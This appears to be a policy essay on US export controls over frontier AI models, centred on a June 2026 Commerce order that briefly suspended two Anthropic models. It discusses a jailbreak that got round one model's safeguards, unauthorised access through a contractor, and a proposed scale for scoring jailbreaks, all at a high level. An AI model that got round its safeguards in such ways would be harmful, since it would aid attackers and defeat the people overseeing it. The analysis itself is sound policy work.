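Export control is the most developed of the powers that could keep a planning model from a rival's general staff. For years the American government applied it to the chips that train AI models but not to the models themselves. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied it to two of Anthropic's models, and within hours the company switched both off for all customers.

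### How a control works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. These regulations cover "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The State Department administers separate rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, for weapons and the technical data for making them.

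BIS usually controls an item by putting it on a list. The exporter looks up the item's classification, checks the destination, recipient and intended use, and applies for a licence if the rules require one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review the applications.

BIS can also write privately to a single company. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that this "is informed" letter imposes a licence requirement at once, without the public notice and comment that normally come before a new rule. BIS has used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the government does not publish the letters, and broader public restrictions often follow them.

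Sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreign person inside the United States can count as an export. If a company in San Francisco gives either to an Indian engineer on a work visa, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to India. American citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons under the rules, wherever they were born.

### Weights, access and outputs

Export controls apply most clearly to model weights. A developer that copies controlled weights to a data centre in Tokyo has clearly exported them. But customers of a closed model never receive its weights. Rozenshtein points out that a control on the weights alone would not cover ordinary users, though it would cover the developer's foreign staff. Under such a control, a foreign military officer could still open an account and ask the model for a plan.

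Controlling access would stop that officer, but it is much harder to justify under existing law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to remote use. The bill was still pending in June, and Mayer Brown sees it as a sign that BIS did not yet have that power.

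A model's outputs can be controlled information too. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that existing law already covers them, because both sets of rules define controlled information by its content. A design for a missile guidance system needs a licence whether an engineer or a model wrote it. The Law Reform Institute, working with a specialist in the arms rules, asked models from four leading American developers straightforward questions. Every model produced information that the arms rules would probably control in at least one category of weapon. Nobody built anything from the answers, so the test does not show whether they would help an arms maker.

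The developer would probably count as the exporter, since it decides who may use the model, and it could face civil penalties even if a user had tricked the model into answering. Published information is exempt, but a model can combine public facts into something nobody has published. To comply fully, a developer would have to classify each answer, which can take an expert hours. It would also need to know each user's nationality and location, both of which users can fake.

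The rules on outputs don't fit staff planning well. Under the arms rules, "technical data" concerns designing, making or operating weapons, which doesn't cover a timetable for moving a brigade through two ports. The arms rules also require approval for "defense services", which include military advice to foreign forces. A retired American general who wrote the timetable for a foreign army would need permission. It is unsettled whether a developer would need permission if its model wrote the timetable, and Just Security found no authoritative guidance from either department on outputs.

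### The withdrawn rule on weights

The first attempt to control models targeted their weights. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which was mostly about chips. It would also have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. The rule exempted models whose weights anyone could download, as well as closed models less powerful than the best downloadable ones.

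The number of training operations is a convenient threshold because it is easy to count, but it does not measure how useful a model would be to an army. Two models trained with the same amount of computation could differ greatly in how much they help a planning staff. A developer with better methods could also reach the same capability with less computation and stay below the threshold.

In May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The Commerce Department said the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with new requirements. The rescission also removed the list entry for model weights, so officials who wanted to restrict a model a year later had no existing category for it.

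The exemption for open weights has outlasted the rule. The dual-use regulations exclude technology that is already published, and the White House's unpublished testing framework of August 2026 also excludes open-weight models. The exemption makes practical sense after publication, because no licence can recall a file that thousands of people have copied, but it makes less sense before then, when a government could still stop the release. It is also the wrong way round for limiting military uplift, because it exempts the models that developers can neither monitor nor cut off.

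### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with heavy safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

Three days later, at 5.21 pm, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, quotes the main passage. Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and faced criminal and civil penalties for doing so without one. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), the deadline was 90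 minutes.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including the Americans whom the order did not cover. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials foresaw this and wanted the model off the market. It cites an Axios report in which an unnamed official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems. If so, the restriction on foreign users was mainly a legal means of recalling the model.

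The trigger was a report from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers of computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable 5 that got round its safeguards. David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, said that the jailbreak gave access to a working "cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), by contrast, describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic says the government had given it only verbal evidence of a problem.

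There may have been a second trigger. Parameter (2026) relays a Semafor report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. The evidence is second-hand and thin, though such access would explain why Lutnick invoked foreign military intelligence. An earlier breach lends the report a little support. According to a machine-written entry in the incident database behind OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), unauthorised users had reached Mythos through a contractor by April.

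The shutdown also affected the government's hackers. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that some NSA analysts learned on 19 June that they would lose Mythos 5, though the agency may have kept earlier versions. The agency's red teams, which attack the government's networks to find weaknesses, had been using Mythos through Project Glasswing. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that the companies Dragos and Cisco kept the older Mythos Preview, while ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost access.

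On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign staff, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his warning that he could change the list "at any time". He lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick's public explanation was that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

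Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic also updated its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. A future order might therefore cut off only foreign users instead of everyone.

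### The legal dispute

Lutnick relied on two provisions. One lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other lets BIS send a letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported skill at hacking gave some factual basis for concern about that risk. But it finds no precedent for the order's use of such a concern to require a licence for every foreign person in the world, from a legal assistant in Canada to a Chinese intelligence officer.

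It is also unclear exactly what the government was controlling. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use another item. Lutnick's letter named the two models but not the items that anyone would develop, produce or use with them.

The most contested point is whether giving someone access to a model "releases" its technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the view that it does "a considerable stretch", because users get answers to their questions but never see the weights or source code. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release.

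The government would most likely reply by pointing to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a rival model on the answers. Anthropic has often accused Chinese developers of doing this, so its warnings would help the government's case. The essay counters that engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules on deemed exports expressly exclude finished programs. This is a strong legal argument, though distillation may be much easier than the laborious reconstruction the rules' drafters had in mind.

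Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and finds its legal framework at least plausible. Some of a model's answers could themselves count as controlled technology, for instance if they helped someone build tools for a cyber attack. Even on that theory, a ban on all foreign access would need evidence that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers, which was the fact in dispute.

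Sanctions law would have been an alternative to export law. It already covers some cloud services, but it bars the government from restricting "informational materials", which may well include a model's answers.

No court ruled on the order. The Next Web (2026) reported in June that Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and has staff in Canada, had asked a federal court to strike it down. Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, says in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that the company dropped the case once access returned. Anthropic complied and negotiated instead of suing. The Commerce Department could therefore send a similar letter again, and the recipient would have no ruling to rely on.

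### Whether an assessment lay behind the order

On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published. They asked which technical evaluations supported the order, who carried them out, and whether the department had tested other models, including open-weight ones, against the same standard. They also asked whether it had followed the consultation and notice procedures that the 2018 statute requires for controls on emerging technology.

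Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, gave partial answers about the order at a House hearing in July. As S&P Global (2026) reports, he said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said this was the job of CAISI, the department's testing centre. He did not describe an evaluation of Fable 5 or name a threshold the model had crossed. He confirmed that no other department had reviewed the order and said the law did not require such a review for a letter of this kind.

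Officials could not have relied on the threshold for a covered frontier model under Executive Order 14409 either, because they had until August to write it. Most likely, they had one worrying report about Fable 5, some knowledge of what the unrestricted model could do, and no agreed rule for deciding how much danger was too much.

The unrestricted model gave grounds for worry. Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems "in hours". An American official later said that Warner had misunderstood and that the work was an authorised test of internal networks. Even by that account, the model was good enough for the NSA's own red teams to want it. But those results came from a model with few safeguards, and a flaw in the version with many safeguards prompted the order.

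Anthropic based its defence on uplift, testing whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7, which anyone can download. Every model Anthropic tried, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the report's one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. On these results, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing that a freely available model could not already provide.

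Anthropic had a lot of money at stake in that conclusion, which covers only the tasks in one report. A different prompt might have got more out of the same model. Still, the best freely available tool is the right comparison, and the government has published no competing figures. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change and found both extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own testers thought well of the safeguards that the order had treated as inadequate.

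After the dispute, Anthropic and several partners began to draft a scale for judging jailbreaks. It would score how far a jailbreak takes users beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. The first criterion measures uplift. A licensing authority could apply it to military planning by assessing how far a model takes officers beyond their existing tools, but would have to decide how much uplift justifies a control before considering any particular company.

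### What a control would do about military uplift

The Commerce Department might not be able to use the provision on military intelligence to restrict the invented planning model, because a general staff is not an intelligence service. Another rule covers ordinary military users in China and some other countries. For China, it applies automatically only to a short list of items, but BIS can extend it to other items by letter. The department could therefore probably find legal grounds for controlling the weights, but a control on access would meet the same objections as the June order.

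The benefit of a control depends on what the rival army could use instead. In the invented case, the new model cuts the work on a plan from 160 officer-days to 10, so a perfectly enforced control would add 150 officer-days to the rival's work on each plan. If someone then released a free model that cut the work to 20 officer-days, the same control would add only 10. The finding that justified the control would then be out of date, even though the controlled model had not changed.

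Foreign substitutes arrive quickly. The Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the June order, as a free download that American officials could not switch off. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) presents the release as the market's response to the order. But a developer can't train a model in a day, so the order could have affected little more than the release's timing and advertising. GLM-5.2 was also weaker than the models it was meant to replace, with hacking skills closer to those of the older Claude Opus 4.6.

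Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. These figures measure which models developers choose, often for their low price, rather than what the models can do. They are still evidence that a foreign user who loses access to an American model has alternatives. While American models are ahead, a control can still delay foreign access to that level of capability, and a few months could matter a good deal in a war.

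Theft is a more basic problem, because thieves ignore licensing rules. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as inventories that inspectors can trace by serial number. Someone can copy a set of weights while leaving the original in place, so nothing is missing from an inventory. The law can punish an employee who sells the weights, and a licence can require better security, but neither helps once a foreign intelligence service has the file. The breach through a contractor in April involved access and apparently not weights, so Anthropic could at least close the accounts.

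Much of the harm from export controls falls on allies. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that allied governments learned from the June order how suddenly they could lose access to a model, which strengthened their case for building their own. A group that includes the defence companies BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK had just announced plans for a "fully sovereign" British frontier model. Even Palantir, which supplies the American military, published advice that customers abroad should use open-weight models to keep control. A worldwide control on the planning model would also leave allied staffs unable to keep pace with American ones.

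The restriction also affects the developer's own staff. Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that a ban on foreigners would exclude most engineers at the leading American laboratories, because up to 70 per cent of technical staff there were born abroad. This overstates the effect, since many of those people will have become citizens or permanent residents. Losing even a fifth of its engineers would still hurt a developer, and Rozenshtein notes that some of them may be the people it needs to repair the safeguards.

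Export controls do not restrict a country's own forces. Supplying a model to the US Army is not an export, however much it adds to the Army's capability. The NSA's loss of access to Mythos 5 was an unintended result of how Anthropic had to comply, and the government restored access within weeks. A government that responded to a finding of military uplift only with export controls would therefore widen its own advantage, which may be its aim, without limiting its own military's use of AI.

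### A licensing authority with other interests

When the American government issued the June order, it was both Anthropic's customer and its opponent in court. Axios reported that the NSA was using Mythos Preview by April, even though the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk (Hawaii Tribune-Herald, *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026). In June the two sides were waiting for the Washington appeals court to rule on the designation.

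After the export order, Pete Hegseth linked it to the Pentagon's contract dispute with Anthropic, writing that "every passing day proves" the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. He had no formal part in the order, and the Commerce Department had not been a party to the failed contract talks. Rozenshtein notes reports that the government had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking skills, which would be odd if those skills were its only concern.

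The administration may have wanted to slow down every model of this kind, and treated the two companies differently because only OpenAI cooperated. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed. The administration says it had also asked Anthropic first and been refused. The Center for American Progress, otherwise a harsh critic of the administration, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another government might have done the same. Without a published threshold, outsiders cannot tell whether the action was an honest judgement about risk or a continuation of the quarrel with Anthropic.

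The government gained more from the episode than a repaired filter. As the controls were lifted, Anthropic promised it expanded early access to new models and their safeguards, technical staff to work with government evaluators, advance copies of its threat reports and a "significant" allocation of computing power for government testing and research. Some of this extended earlier cooperation, and most of it would improve testing. But in his letter of 26 June, Lutnick listed the company's commitment to work with the government among the reasons for relaxing the controls. An agency that wants a model can gain more from the power to license it than from a purchase contract, where the supplier can set a price or refuse to sell.

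The ordinary licensing procedure would not remove the conflict, because the Defense Department, which had excluded Anthropic, would have had a formal say as a reviewer in whether the company could sell abroad. A letter avoids that review but leaves the decision with one secretary. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Disclosure would matter most for assessing uplift, because a company could then challenge the baseline, as Anthropic tried to do on its blog.

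### China's draft controls

China, whose developers supply many of the foreign substitutes, proposed export controls on 16 October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft lists 23 AI technologies, some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

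| | American rule of January 2025 | American order of June 2026 | Chinese draft of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Weights of closed models above 10²⁶ training operations | Two named models | 23 technologies, including the deployment of restricted models overseas |
| Use over the internet | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Open weights | Exempt | Not affected | Exempt if already public; simpler licensing for open-source exports |
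| Form | Published rule | Private letter to one company | Published draft |
| Outcome | Withdrawn before companies had to comply | Lifted after 18 days | Not yet final |

China's draft does not restrict remote use, so it avoids the hardest legal question in the American case. A foreign ministry could keep using a Chinese model through its website but might not be able to install a restricted one on its own servers. This difference is large for military customers, since few armed forces would enter their war plans into a website run from another country. The draft could therefore withhold a good deal of military uplift from foreign forces with little effect on civilian sales. Like the American measures, it does not limit what the country's own army may use.

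The provision on open-source exports could matter most outside China. Models that are already public would stay free, but new ones would still need a simplified licence, which Beijing could use to delay or refuse the release of a future Kimi or GLM. If it did, the best free model available elsewhere would improve more slowly. American controls on closed models would then deny foreign armies more than they do now, because their effect depends partly on how good the free Chinese alternatives are.
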